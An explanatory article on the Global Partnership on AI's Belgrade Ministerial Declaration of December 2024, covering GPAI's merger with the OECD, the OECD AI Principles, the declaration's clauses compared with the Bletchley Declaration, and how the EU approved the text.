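# The Belgrade Ministerial Declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, December 2024

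## The Global Partnership on AI and its merger with the OECD

The Belgrade Ministerial Declaration is a two-page, non-binding statement by the ministers and representatives of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), dated 4 December 2024. It was their first such statement since GPAI merged with the artificial intelligence (AI) policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. GPAI (2024) promised to build on the OECD AI Principles, a set of standards that predates GPAI.

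### GPAI from 2020 to 2024

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on 15 June 2020. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The idea came out of the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 in 2018 and 2019 (OECD, 2020). In EU law, GPAI stands for "general-purpose AI" instead.

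According to the Brookings commentary *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), Canada and France first proposed a more ambitious body, an International Panel on AI modelled on the United Nations climate science panel. The United States stayed out until 2020, then joined partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The name was changed because the Trump administration disliked the association with the climate panel. The United States also supported the OECD as host and suggested the OECD's principles as the foundation, so the partnership had ties to the OECD from the start, before the 2024 merger.

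The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave GPAI the task of bridging "the gap between theory and practice on AI" through research and applied projects. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) defined its role more precisely. The partnership was to apply AI principles rather than write new norms or policy, its work excluded national defence, and membership created no legally binding rights or obligations.

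The Multistakeholder Expert Group did most of GPAI's substantive work. Its members were experts from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations who served as individuals. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put their number at 100 to 150, each volunteering six to eight hours a month. Four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A centre in Montreal supported the first two groups and a centre in Paris supported the others, each with national funding. NICT, a Japanese public research institute, announced a third centre in *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024), two days before the merger became public.

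Governments had the final say through a Council, which met once a year at ministerial level and three times at working level. The Council could decide by a two-thirds majority. A twelve-member Steering Committee below it drew up the work plan, and experts held six of the committee's seats.

The OECD housed GPAI's secretariat in Paris and was a permanent observer on all its governing bodies. Yet every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity and that the contents did not reflect the views of the OECD or its members.

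### The OECD AI Principles

The "OECD AI Principles" are a Recommendation that the OECD's governing council adopted in May 2019 and revised in November 2023 and May 2024. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere, and the OECD counted 47 adherents, including the EU, when it announced the May 2024 revision (OECD, 2024).

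The text in force, OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has two halves. The first consists of five principles for AI systems. They concern everyone with a stake in AI, but most of the duties fall on "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who play an active part in a system's life from design to retirement:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** steer AI towards good outcomes for people and the planet, including less inequality and a protected environment.
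- **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy:** respect these throughout a system's life, and keep humans able to oversee it.
- **Transparency and explainability:** let people know when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the output.
- **Robustness, security and safety:** make systems that work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, without unreasonable risk.
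- **Accountability:** answer for the system's working, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every phase.

The other half consists of five recommendations to governments:

- **Research and development:** invest public money, and encourage private money, in trustworthy AI, open-source tools and open datasets.
- **An inclusive ecosystem:** widen access to data, computing power, connectivity and know-how.
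- **Governance and policy environment:** test systems in controlled settings, keep regulation under review, and make rules work across borders.
- **Human capacity and the labour market:** teach people the skills to use AI, and support workers whom it displaces.
- **International co-operation:** share knowledge, develop common technical standards, and measure progress with comparable indicators.

The OECD's 2024 revision changed the safety principle, which had three parts in the 2019 wording: AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk; AI actors should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable; and AI actors should manage risk systematically across the system's life. The OECD added security risks to the first part and moved the other two to the accountability principle, reasoning that they apply to all the principles, not just safety. It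 also added that there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely take out of service AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour".

In the report that prepared the revision, OECD (2024) linked that clause to discussions of humans losing control over AI systems, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. The clause is the closest the Principles come to the worry that a system might resist or escape correction, but it is loosely drafted. The Principles expressly make AI actors responsible for traceability and risk management, but the override clause does not specify who must provide the mechanisms or what counts as "undue" harm. A second addition calls for mechanisms to protect the integrity of information, where technically feasible and with respect for freedom of expression.

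The other changes were smaller. The human rights principle now covers intentional and unintentional misuse, as well as disinformation that AI amplifies. The accountability principle lists risks to labour and intellectual property rights, and the principles now explicitly mention environmental sustainability. The November 2023 revision had already adjusted the definition of an AI system so that it clearly covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

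The revision left a small gap in the commitments of GPAI's members. A country could join either by adhering to the Recommendation or by endorsing a copy of the principles in an annex to GPAI's terms of reference, and that copy had the 2019 wording. India, Senegal and Serbia were not among the adherents that the OECD listed at the end of 2023, so their commitment was to the annex, which has no clause on overriding or retiring a dangerous system. India chaired GPAI in 2024, and Serbia was due to chair it next. The gap mattered less after July 2024, when GPAI's ministers reaffirmed a collective commitment to the Recommendation itself in the New Delhi Declaration (GPAI, 2024).

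### The integrated partnership of July 2024

The immediate cause of the merger was that a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat expired in December 2023, and GPAI's members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a more durable one. According to GPAI's (2024) concept note for the merger, the group proposed either keeping the existing structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or creating a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The members' representatives chose the joint partnership on 7 March. They approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval.

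Brookings' commentary identifies three deeper causes. First, Canada and France ran the centres that organised all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership. Second, contributions were voluntary or minimal, which made the budget unstable and staff turnover high. Third, the experts had joined expecting to shape policy, but several governments, including the United States, insisted that policy belonged to officials meeting elsewhere. The commentary is favourable to the OECD throughout, and GPAI's own account mentions only the lapsed agreement. But some of GPAI's documents are consistent with the commentary's explanation. When the members chose the merger, one of the priorities they set was that operations should serve the partnership's members, which suggests that some members thought they did not already do so.

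The ministers announced the resulting "integrated partnership" in New Delhi on 3-4 July 2024. According to OECD (2024), it has 44 countries on six continents. These are the OECD's 38 members and the six GPAI countries outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU also takes part. GPAI had 29 members before the merger, according to the list on its *Community* page. A comparison of the two memberships shows that sixteen OECD countries joined without ever having belonged to GPAI, including the Slovak Republic, which would soon become co-chair.

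The important phrase for the six countries outside the OECD was "equal footing". The concept note defines this as making no distinction between members in the partnership's discussions, decisions and programme of work, and it foresees that nationals of all members can apply for jobs in the secretariat. The six have an equal voice on what GPAI does, but the partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure, which they did not write, and its budget is part of the overall OECD budget. They also pay less than before. The concept note proposed an annual fee of €20,000 for members that do not contribute to the OECD's core budget, compared with €54,000 under the old arrangement.

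New members no longer have the choice that India, Senegal and Serbia had. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country must adhere to the Recommendation itself to join, and existing members must approve its entry by consensus.

Three bodies govern the partnership. Ministers meet in the Council, normally once a year, to set the general direction. The concept note envisaged that the Council would adopt a statement or declaration at each meeting, and the Belgrade Declaration is one of these. The Plenary makes most of the decisions. It meets at least twice a year to settle the work programme, admit members and approve publications. It decides by consensus, whereas the old Council could outvote a minority. A Steering Group of interested members and outside stakeholders prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but takes no decisions.

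The merger also joined GPAI's Multistakeholder Expert Group with ONE AI, an informal network of experts that the OECD had set up in February 2020. ONE AI had groups on AI incidents, risk and accountability, computing and climate, and other subjects. The three support centres continued, still with national funding, and each gained a seat on the Steering Group.

On paper, the experts gained closer contact with governments but lost formal power. They no longer hold half the seats on a decision-making committee, and their working groups' co-chairs attend the Plenary as observers, without a vote. Experts used to publish under GPAI's name on their own responsibility, with a disclaimer. Now a report carries the GPAI and OECD logos only if the Plenary approves it, and experts who want to work outside the official programme must use a separate "affiliated" brand, after members have had three weeks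 to comment. Brookings reports that some experts had thought they were there to make policy, so the new rules at least clarify their role.

### The Belgrade summit

The new Plenary first met on 12-13 November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade three weeks later. GPAI (2025) describes the ministers' meeting as the first Council meeting since the New Delhi announcement. It was part of a summit held on 3-4 December at the Palace of Serbia. Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024) lists the organisers as the National Assembly, the government, the science ministry, the state office for IT and the United Nations Development Programme, with support from Serbia's president and the OECD.

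NITRA's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit opened in Belgrade* (2024), an announcement from Serbia's science ministry, gives the host's own attendance figures of more than 130 delegates and 1,000 experts. It calls the summit the country's largest international gathering since the 60th anniversary of the Non-Aligned Movement. The public programme from GPAI (2024) covered jobs in emerging markets, deepfakes, data governance in the public sector, lessons from AI regulation, and the ethics and safety of AI.

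Serbia and the Slovak Republic co-chaired the summit, a pairing that reflected the merger. The pre-merger GPAI had elected Serbia to succeed India, and the Slovak Republic chaired the OECD's working party on AI governance.

In an opening speech, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann set out four priorities for the partnership's work. The first was to help countries write and assess national AI policies, with a toolkit for checking them against the Principles. Cormann said governments had gone from a handful of national AI strategies in 2016 to more than 50 strategic and government-wide initiatives in 2024. The second was measurement, through a database of public cloud computing and an index of countries' AI patents, investment, computing infrastructure and skills. The fourth was a technical standard for measuring AI's environmental impact.

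The third priority was safety, for which Cormann proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents and hazards. He cited a 53-fold rise since late 2022 in generative AI incidents and hazards reported by reputable news outlets. However, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the count starts near zero, and it rises with press interest and the number of users as well as with harm. A reporting framework would give governments better data than news reports. Cormann did not mention the clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems that the OECD had added seven months earlier.

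The priorities drew more on the OECD's earlier work than on GPAI's. Before the merger, the OECD's expert network, ONE AI, had groups on an AI index, on incidents, and on computing and climate, and three of the four priorities continued their subjects. None of the four came from data governance or the future of work, two of GPAI's original themes, though the ministers put both at the top of the list of topics in their declaration.

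## What the declaration says

The declaration is written as one long sentence whose subject is "We, the ministers and representatives". Ten preambular clauses, which open with participles such as "Recalling", give the ministers' reasons for acting. Seven operative clauses follow, which open with plain verbs such as "Call" or "Support" and set out what the ministers will do or ask of others.

### The clauses in order

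The ministers began with their shared values of individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights. They recalled the New Delhi announcement of the integrated partnership and confirmed that its official name is GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They commended India and the Slovak Republic for their leadership in 2024. They also supported Serbia's effort to "drive consensus" on the new model, which suggests that the members still had matters to settle five months after the merger. In the fifth clause, they credited GPAI and the OECD with leadership in technical analysis and evidence-based policy.

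AI first appears in the sixth clause, which covers its potential to help with the world's most pressing challenges and to foster sustainable development. The seventh is about digital divides between and within countries. In the eighth, the ministers called it "of critical interest to GPAI" to seize AI's opportunities and mitigate its risks, and in the ninth they took note of other international efforts to deal with the pace of AI development. The tenth, "Committing", contains their promise on safe AI and leads into the operative half of the declaration.

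In the first and longest operative clause, the ministers affirmed that GPAI would continue to produce analysis and best practices on "key topics" and gave eight examples: jobs and labour; the governance and protection of data, including privacy; intellectual property; finding and reducing risks; environmental effects; sustainable agriculture; biotechnology; and closing global AI divides.

Next they called on governments, international organisations, companies, universities, technical communities, unions and civil society to engage with GPAI. They supported spreading information about its work and acknowledged India's part in raising GPAI's profile through online meetings. They looked forward to gaining new members and to contributing to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. They committed in the sixth clause to continuing their discussions, and mentioned the role of the sciences.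 They promised in the last clause to meet again in Bratislava.

By a rough count, nine of the declaration's seventeen clauses concern the partnership's own name, leadership, record, publicity, membership or meetings. The recent merger partly explains this focus, as this was the first declaration after it, but little of the two-page text is about AI.

### Three references to the OECD AI Principles

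The ministers invoked the OECD AI Principles three times, for a different purpose each time.

The declaration first refers to the OECD Recommendation in its "Recalling" clause. This reference gives the basis of the partnership and repeats what ministers had announced in New Delhi. The ministers put "OECD AI Principles" in brackets after "OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence", so the short name covers the whole Recommendation, including the half addressed to governments.

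The second is in the "Committing" clause, which makes the Principles and GPAI's own work the foundation for promoting safe AI. The ministers wrote no safety standard of their own, so most of the promise's content comes from the Recommendation, including the 2024 provision on overriding or retiring systems that misbehave. But the ministers undertook only to "build on" the principles, which a government could do by sponsoring a study. That wording is weaker than the Recommendation's, in which the OECD asks adherents to "promote and implement" the principles.

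In the third reference, the ministers hoped to welcome new members and work with outsiders who have "a shared commitment to the OECD AI Principles". The requirements for membership are stricter than this statement of values. Besides formally adhering to the Principles, an applicant must show the OECD that it plays a proactive role in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights and that it can nominate knowledgeable experts.

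The declaration mentions no other set of principles, although in July GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed both the OECD's AI recommendation and the AI ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

### Trustworthy and human-centric AI

The tenth preambular clause uses seven adjectives to describe the AI the ministers want. Its development and use should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the technologies themselves should be "human-centric, ethical, rights-respecting and inclusive". "Trustworthy" also appears in the "Recalling" clause, next to "innovative", and the ministers did not define any of these words.

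The OECD Recommendation that the declaration refers to only partly clarifies what "trustworthy" and "human-centric" mean. It defines five terms (AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders), but not these two. The heading over its five principles, "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", implies that AI is trustworthy if it meets them. When the OECD announced the merger, it similarly described human-centric, safe, secure and trustworthy AI as "embodied in" the principles.

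The Principles come closest to defining "human-centric" in the human rights principle, which lists "human-centred values" including equality, dignity, autonomy, privacy, fairness and labour rights. The list does not provide a test for whether a use of AI is human-centric. For example, a city might want cameras that find missing children by scanning every passer-by's face. The Principles include both the children's safety and everyone else's privacy, but do not rank them.

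The ministers refer twice to the "AI system lifecycle", which the Recommendation defines as running from planning, data collection and model building through testing and deployment to operation and retirement. Their promise therefore covers what a developer does before release as well as how people use the product.

### Safety, and the comparison with Bletchley

The commitment to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is in the preamble. The declaration is not binding, but the ministers set out what comes next in its seven operative clauses, and none of these commits GPAI's members to making AI safer. The closest is "risk identification and mitigation", the fourth of eight topics for study. The ministers mentioned risk in two other clauses but never gave an example, so it is unclear whether they meant biased lending, leaked data or a system that its operators can no longer control.

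Thirteen months earlier, at the first AI Safety Summit in England, 28 countries and the EU had agreed a far more specific statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It concentrates on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, plus some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named two sources of risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly means systems that do something other than what people want.

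The Bletchley signatories also said that developers of frontier systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing and evaluating those systems, and encouraged openness about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments' own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies in proportion to them. Like the Belgrade text, the Bletchley declaration was non-binding, and qualifiers such as "as appropriate" soften much of it. The two declarations differ mainly in how clearly their signatories described the problem.

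The Belgrade ministers did not mention frontier AI, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They mentioned private enterprises once, among those invited "to engage with us". At Bletchley, governments had said they were "especially concerned" about frontier AI in biotechnology. The Belgrade ministers only listed biotechnology as a topic, between sustainable agriculture and global divides, and did not specify whether they had new medicines or new pathogens in mind.

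This omission may be a weakness because a ministerial declaration is supposed to steer the work programme, and officials can more easily neglect a danger that ministers never named. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* made a similar complaint about the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, held two months later, faulting it for having no substantial commitments to AI safety even though the International AI Safety Report was already out. Jessica Galissaire blamed the drafting process, telling Euronews (2025) that when so many countries write together, the smallest common denominator often yields "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". This could also apply to Belgrade, where 44 countries sought consensus. But the number of countries can't be the whole explanation, since the Bletchley signatories included both the United States and China and still agreed on the word "catastrophic".

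The other view is that the wording suits GPAI's purpose. Under its original terms of reference, GPAI assesses scientific, technical and socio-economic information about AI's impacts and runs projects that inform its members' policies, so a list of research topics is a reasonable way for ministers to steer it. Governments could also deal with frontier AI at the AI summits. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes these summits as the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers of frontier models signed safety commitments, which GPAI had no mandate to demand.

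GPAI's experts were working on safety, even though the declaration says little about it. Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2024) wrote *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* for a GPAI project on the safety and assurance of generative AI, with help from the Tokyo centre.

Doubts about catastrophic risk are no reason for the declaration to leave out misuse or testing. Some people would approve of its omitting catastrophic risk. Lewis Liu, head of the machine-learning startup Eigen Technologies, told The Next Web that the Bletchley warning of catastrophe rested on "a deeply flawed analysis" and an agenda set by big technology companies that wanted to dominate policy-making.

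The declaration's failure to name the risks does justify the charge that it is weak. GPAI's mandate explains why the ministers put no duties on developers, but it doesn't explain this omission. A body that analyses policy can still say what it will analyse, and the ministers' list was specific enough to include sustainable agriculture, so it could also have included frontier models.

Several GPAI members have since used much plainer language elsewhere. In November 2026 Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway joined Bahrain, ten AI companies and several civil society groups in signing the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "model misalignment, including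 loss of control". A declaration signed only by the six governments that chose to join can go further than one that needs the agreement of all 44.

### Inclusion and development

Gender and disability both appear in the last of the eight topics, as areas in which GPAI will study how to bridge global AI divides. The declaration states an aim for disability, "eliminating barriers faced by persons with disabilities", but lists gender without one. The OECD Principles list gender among the inequalities to reduce but do not mention disability.

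The declaration does not define "gender", so one delegation said in a written note that it understood the term as in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The statute defines gender as the two sexes, male and female, in the context of society. GPAI put the note in a footnote to the minutes without naming the delegation. Because the note is not part of the declaration, the other members did not adopt that definition, but they did not adopt a broader one either.

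The ministers looked forward to welcoming "developing and emerging economies" as members, but they set no target and offered applicants no help. Of the OECD's conditions for joining, the ability to nominate AI experts is likely to be the hardest for poorer countries to meet.

The ministers also recognised the need to narrow digital divides "between and within developed and developing countries", so their concern includes people in rich countries whom AI has left behind. They named some inequalities, including those in infrastructure, data and resources, and listed sustainable agriculture as a separate topic. Their remedy was mostly for GPAI to study strategies for closing the gaps and publicise its work so that "all nations can benefit".

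That could help a ministry that needs a model for its AI strategy, but it would do little for a university without computing power. The ministers promised no funds, equipment or training. The Bletchley signatories weren't much more generous, but they welcomed policies to help developing countries with "AI capacity building". The Belgrade text doesn't use that phrase, although it puts more emphasis on development.

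### What an outsider could check

Researchers at the University of Toronto have graded governments' compliance with G7 summit promises since 1996. Their handbook, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), offers a way to test the operative clauses. A commitment must be a discrete, precise and politically binding statement of future action that the members agreed collectively. "Commit" and "reaffirm commitment" count as binding, "support" counts sometimes, and "call on" usually does not. Goals such as "peace" or "well-being" are normally too general to measure on their own. With that test in mind, the seven clauses look like this:

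| Verb | Who is to act | On what | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Affirm | GPAI | Analysis and best practices on eight listed topics | Partly. Publications are visible, but there is no number, date or order of priority. |
| 2. Call upon | Governments, companies, unions and other stakeholders | Engaging with GPAI to advance its vision | Hardly. Those addressed agreed to nothing, and "engage" could mean almost anything. |
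| 3. Support | Not stated | Spreading information about GPAI's work | Partly. Anyone can see what GPAI publishes, but not whether "all nations" benefit. |
| 4. Look forward | GPAI's members | Admitting new members and working with outsiders | Partly. The membership list is public, but there is no target. |
| 5. Acknowledge, look forward | The ministers | Attending and contributing to the Paris summit in February 2025 | Mostly. Attendance is easy to check, a contribution less so. |
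| 6. Affirm | The ministers, through GPAI | Continuing "constructive dialogue" | Barely. Almost any meeting would do. |
| 7. Look forward, committing | The ministers, with Serbia and the Slovak Republic in the lead | Meeting again in Bratislava | Yes. The place and the group are both specific. |

The clauses about meetings are the easiest to check, and those about AI are much harder. Either one paper on employment or fifty papers on all eight topics could count as "continued commitment" to the first clause. The safety promise in the preamble uses a strong verb, "committing", but would probably fail the Toronto test for precision because "support and promote" doesn't name an action anyone could check.

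The Bratislava promise is the easiest to check, though even its wording is slightly loose. The ministers gave 2025 as the year for "continuing this conversation", not for the meeting itself. According to GPAI's minutes, which are clearer, the chair told delegations that the Slovak Republic would host the next Council at the end of 2025.

The declaration has no budget, reporting duty or means of enforcement. The notice of its approval by EU governments, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), classes it among "non-binding instruments". The missing budget is unremarkable because GPAI leaves money and the detailed work programme to the Plenary. The ministers could, however, have asked for a progress report at their next meeting, and they did not. Under the Recommendation, the OECD's digital policy committee must report on implementation within five years of the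 latest revision, by May 2029, but that review concerns the Principles, not what the ministers promised in Belgrade.

The text alone is good evidence of what GPAI's members agreed, but not of why. Twenty of the 44 countries had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including New Zealand, which joined in October 2024. The other 24 may have resisted similar wording, or perhaps nobody proposed it. The text would be the same in either case. It is also not evidence of the declaration's effect. GPAI's experts were already working on the safety of generative AI in 2024, so more such work in 2025 would not prove that the ministers had prompted it.

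## How the text was negotiated and adopted

No earlier drafts of the Belgrade Declaration are public. But GPAI's previous declarations show what its ministers had agreed to before, and the minutes of the Belgrade meeting and the EU's approval papers partly cover the final weeks.

### Comparison with earlier declarations

The Belgrade text has no list of risks like the one in the July 2024 New Delhi Declaration. In July, GPAI's ministers acknowledged "emerging risks and challenges posed by AI systems, particularly advanced AI systems", including safety, security, malicious use, disinformation, biases that lead to discrimination, and a lack of transparency and fairness. They also mentioned human rights, the wellbeing of children, democratic values and unfair competition, among other concerns.

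The December declaration kept five of July's concerns as topics for study: employment, personal data, intellectual property, the environment and digital divides. It no longer named malicious use, disinformation, bias or the wellbeing of children, or used the phrase "advanced AI systems", though GPAI could still study any of these under "risk identification and mitigation". The concerns it kept are mostly side effects of AI that works as intended, such as lost jobs, while those it omitted mostly involve people misusing AI or systems going wrong.

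The ministers also dropped their July commitment to UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. In July they had named the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, along with the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In Belgrade they took note of "ongoing international discussions and initiatives" and named only the coming Paris summit.

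The new study topics since July were biotechnology, sustainable agriculture, gender and the barriers faced by disabled people. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), also agreed in New Delhi, had already made agriculture a "new thematic priority" and included a long paragraph on food production, soil and extreme weather. None of the earlier declarations mentions biotechnology or disability. Gender had appeared only in July's annex, in a line about balance among the experts.

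GPAI's ministers have issued four declarations in all, beginning with the one that GPAI (2022) adopted in Tokyo. The full set puts the differences between July and December in a longer perspective:

| | Tokyo, November 2022 | New Delhi, December 2023 | New Delhi, July 2024 | Belgrade, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | No | Yes | No |
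| List of risks | No | Yes, including disinformation, unemployment and threats to human rights | Yes, the longest, adding malicious use, bias and harm to children | No |
| Outside initiatives named | None | Hiroshima, Bletchley, G20 | Hiroshima, Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, G20, Council of Europe | Paris |
| Sustainable agriculture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Of these declarations, only the July one cited UNESCO's recommendation. The Tokyo ministers thanked UNESCO for its support as an observer, and the December 2023 ministers listed it among the bodies GPAI should work with, but neither group cited the recommendation. The co-chairs' summary statement from the ministerial meeting after Belgrade (GPAI, 2026) does not cite it either, and describes the partnership's mission as "grounded in the OECD AI Principles". By leaving the recommendation out, the Belgrade declaration returned to GPAI's usual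 practice. On risks, by contrast, it dropped something that the two previous declarations had included.

The ministers had also dropped a commitment to act at home before they met in Belgrade. In December 2023 they had promised to keep working "within our respective jurisdictions" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including, as appropriate, through regulation and standards. Neither of the 2024 declarations repeated that promise.

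The ministers' description of GPAI also changed. In December 2023 they wanted to strengthen its "independent and unique identity", and in July they recalled that aim while announcing the merger. In Belgrade they called it "unique, diverse and inclusive" and spoke of "convergence with the work of the OECD". They no longer used the word "independent", which is unsurprising since the partnership now works under the OECD's rules of procedure.

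Comparing the July and Belgrade declarations can't show that anyone changed their mind. Because of the merger, a much larger group negotiated the Belgrade text than had agreed to the July one. The declarations also had different purposes, since the July ministers had to explain the merger and spent about half of their nineteen paragraphs on it.

### The Council meeting of 4 December

The GPAI Council discussed the declaration in a two-and-a-half-hour session, with some ministers in Belgrade and others online. Serbia's science minister, Jelena Begović, chaired it. According to GPAI's minutes, the declaration was the fourth of five agenda items, after updates from the Plenary and the experts. Members had already done most of the negotiating in earlier drafting sessions.

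Begović first reported that, after those sessions, one member had proposed deleting the word "we" from the start of each sentence to avoid repetition and match previous declarations. Begović had accepted the change because she considered it not substantive. It matches the style of the Tokyo and July 2024 texts, but most paragraphs of the December 2023 declaration begin with "We".

The delegations then welcomed the text. Several wanted a more diverse membership, and others wanted a stronger role for outside stakeholders. The minutes record a consensus that GPAI's future work should take account of "safe, trustworthy, human centric and transparent AI", while fostering innovation. The declaration does not mention transparency.

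The only disagreement recorded in the minutes was over a suggestion to add a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Begović recalled how members had negotiated the draft and proposed keeping the negotiated text, since the membership "was not fully aligned" on including such a reference. She added that continued collaboration with UNESCO was important to GPAI. A UNESCO representative was on the list of attendees, and the merger terms allowed UNESCO to remain an observer.

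Begović's answer suggests that members had already discussed the reference in the drafting sessions and failed to agree, but it does not show how many opposed it. The text needed consensus, so one firm objection could have been enough to block it. It is unclear whether any government had reversed its position since July, when GPAI's members accepted the same reference, or whether the resistance came only from countries that had joined since. A government could also support the UNESCO Recommendation but prefer a declaration based only on the OECD's.

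One delegation relied on Article 7(3) of the Rome Statute for the meaning of "gender", which the article says "refers to the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society". The delegation also tied the declaration's reference to gender gaps to "equality before the law and non-discrimination principles".

Lubaale (2026), in *Gender Based Crimes In International Law*, traces that definition's phrase "within the context of society" to politically sensitive negotiations over the statute. The negotiators chose ambiguous wording so that governments with opposing views could all accept it. A reader can stress "two sexes" and take the definition as biological, or stress "society" and include social roles. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court take a broad view. Lubaale cites their 2023 policy in explaining that gender-based crimes can target people for their gender identity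 or expression. GPAI's members can therefore learn from the note which definition the delegation uses, but not how the delegation interprets it.

Finally, one delegation supported the text but asked for more time to complete its internal approvals. Begović proposed that the declaration count as adopted once every delegation had finished its procedures, and that the secretariat then notify members and publish it. The delegations agreed. The summit programme, on OECD's *Closing of the GPAI Summit in Belgrade* (2024), had listed the session as "adoption of the declaration", but the ministers reached consensus only on the wording that day.

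### Approval by the European Union

The minutes do not name the delegation that needed more time. Begović told reporters the same afternoon that the EU still had to complete an administrative procedure by the end of the year, according to *Begovic* (2024), a report from the Serbian news agency Tanjug.

The EU takes part in GPAI in its own right, alongside those of its member states that belong. The European Commission negotiates texts like the declaration for the EU, but the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, has to approve them even when they are not binding. The Council's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) explains this requirement by citing a July 2016 judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice confirmed the Council's powers over how non-binding instruments with outside countries and organisations are negotiated and agreed. The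 EU institutions then wrote administrative arrangements so that the Council would receive the texts in good time.

The EU's procedure for approving the Belgrade declaration began before the summit. The Austrian Parliament's *Note on the Commission's intention to negotiate and endorse the Declaration* (2024) is a catalogue entry for a paper of 18 November in which the Commission told member states of its plans. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2024) scheduled a possible start to the procedure for 21 November, in its working party on telecommunications. On 4 December, the day the ministers met, the Council issued the working party's next agenda, another *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2024), which scheduled the "2nd stage", approval, for 10 December. EU officials had therefore planned by the day of the summit, and perhaps from the outset,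 to approve the text afterwards.

The last steps took two days. On 18 December, the EU member states' ambassadors decided to use a written procedure, in which governments vote by email. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2025) lists the declaration among the items that needed no discussion. The Council's *Written Procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration of the Summit* (2024) asked governments to answer yes or no by noon on 19 December. They could attach statements but not amend the text. The Council announced on 19 December that all delegations had voted in favour.

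The unanimous vote shows that no EU government objected strongly enough to vote no, including those of Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania, which were not GPAI members at the time. A unanimous vote of this kind is weak evidence of enthusiasm.

The delay was routine. For the July declaration, the Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Global India AI Summit Ministerial Declaration* (2024) opened a vote on 24 July. The Council reported on 26 July that all delegations had approved, 22 days after the New Delhi meeting ended, compared with 15 days after Belgrade. It approved the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit more quickly, on 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened, although it had to extend the voting deadline twice.

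### The date of adoption and the number of adopters

The declaration is dated 4 December 2024 but was adopted between 19 and 26 December. Under the rule that the delegations accepted in Belgrade, adoption came when the last of them finished its procedures. The EU voted on 19 December, and Serbia's science ministry announced on 26 December that the declaration had been "officially adopted". The Government of Serbia had headed its 4 December news item "Belgrade Declaration receives full support" and used "adopted" only for its later news item.

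Press reports differ on whether 44 or 45 countries adopted the declaration, but only because they count the EU differently. According to the Serbian Government's announcement, 44 member states and the European Union adopted it, making 45 participants. Tanjug reported 45 countries on 4 December, apparently counting the EU as one. Tanjug's 26 December report (2024) gave the ministry's figure of 44 states and the EU, but also quoted Begović as saying that 44 countries had adopted the text. The OECD also counts the EU separately from the member countries, which have numbered 46 since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

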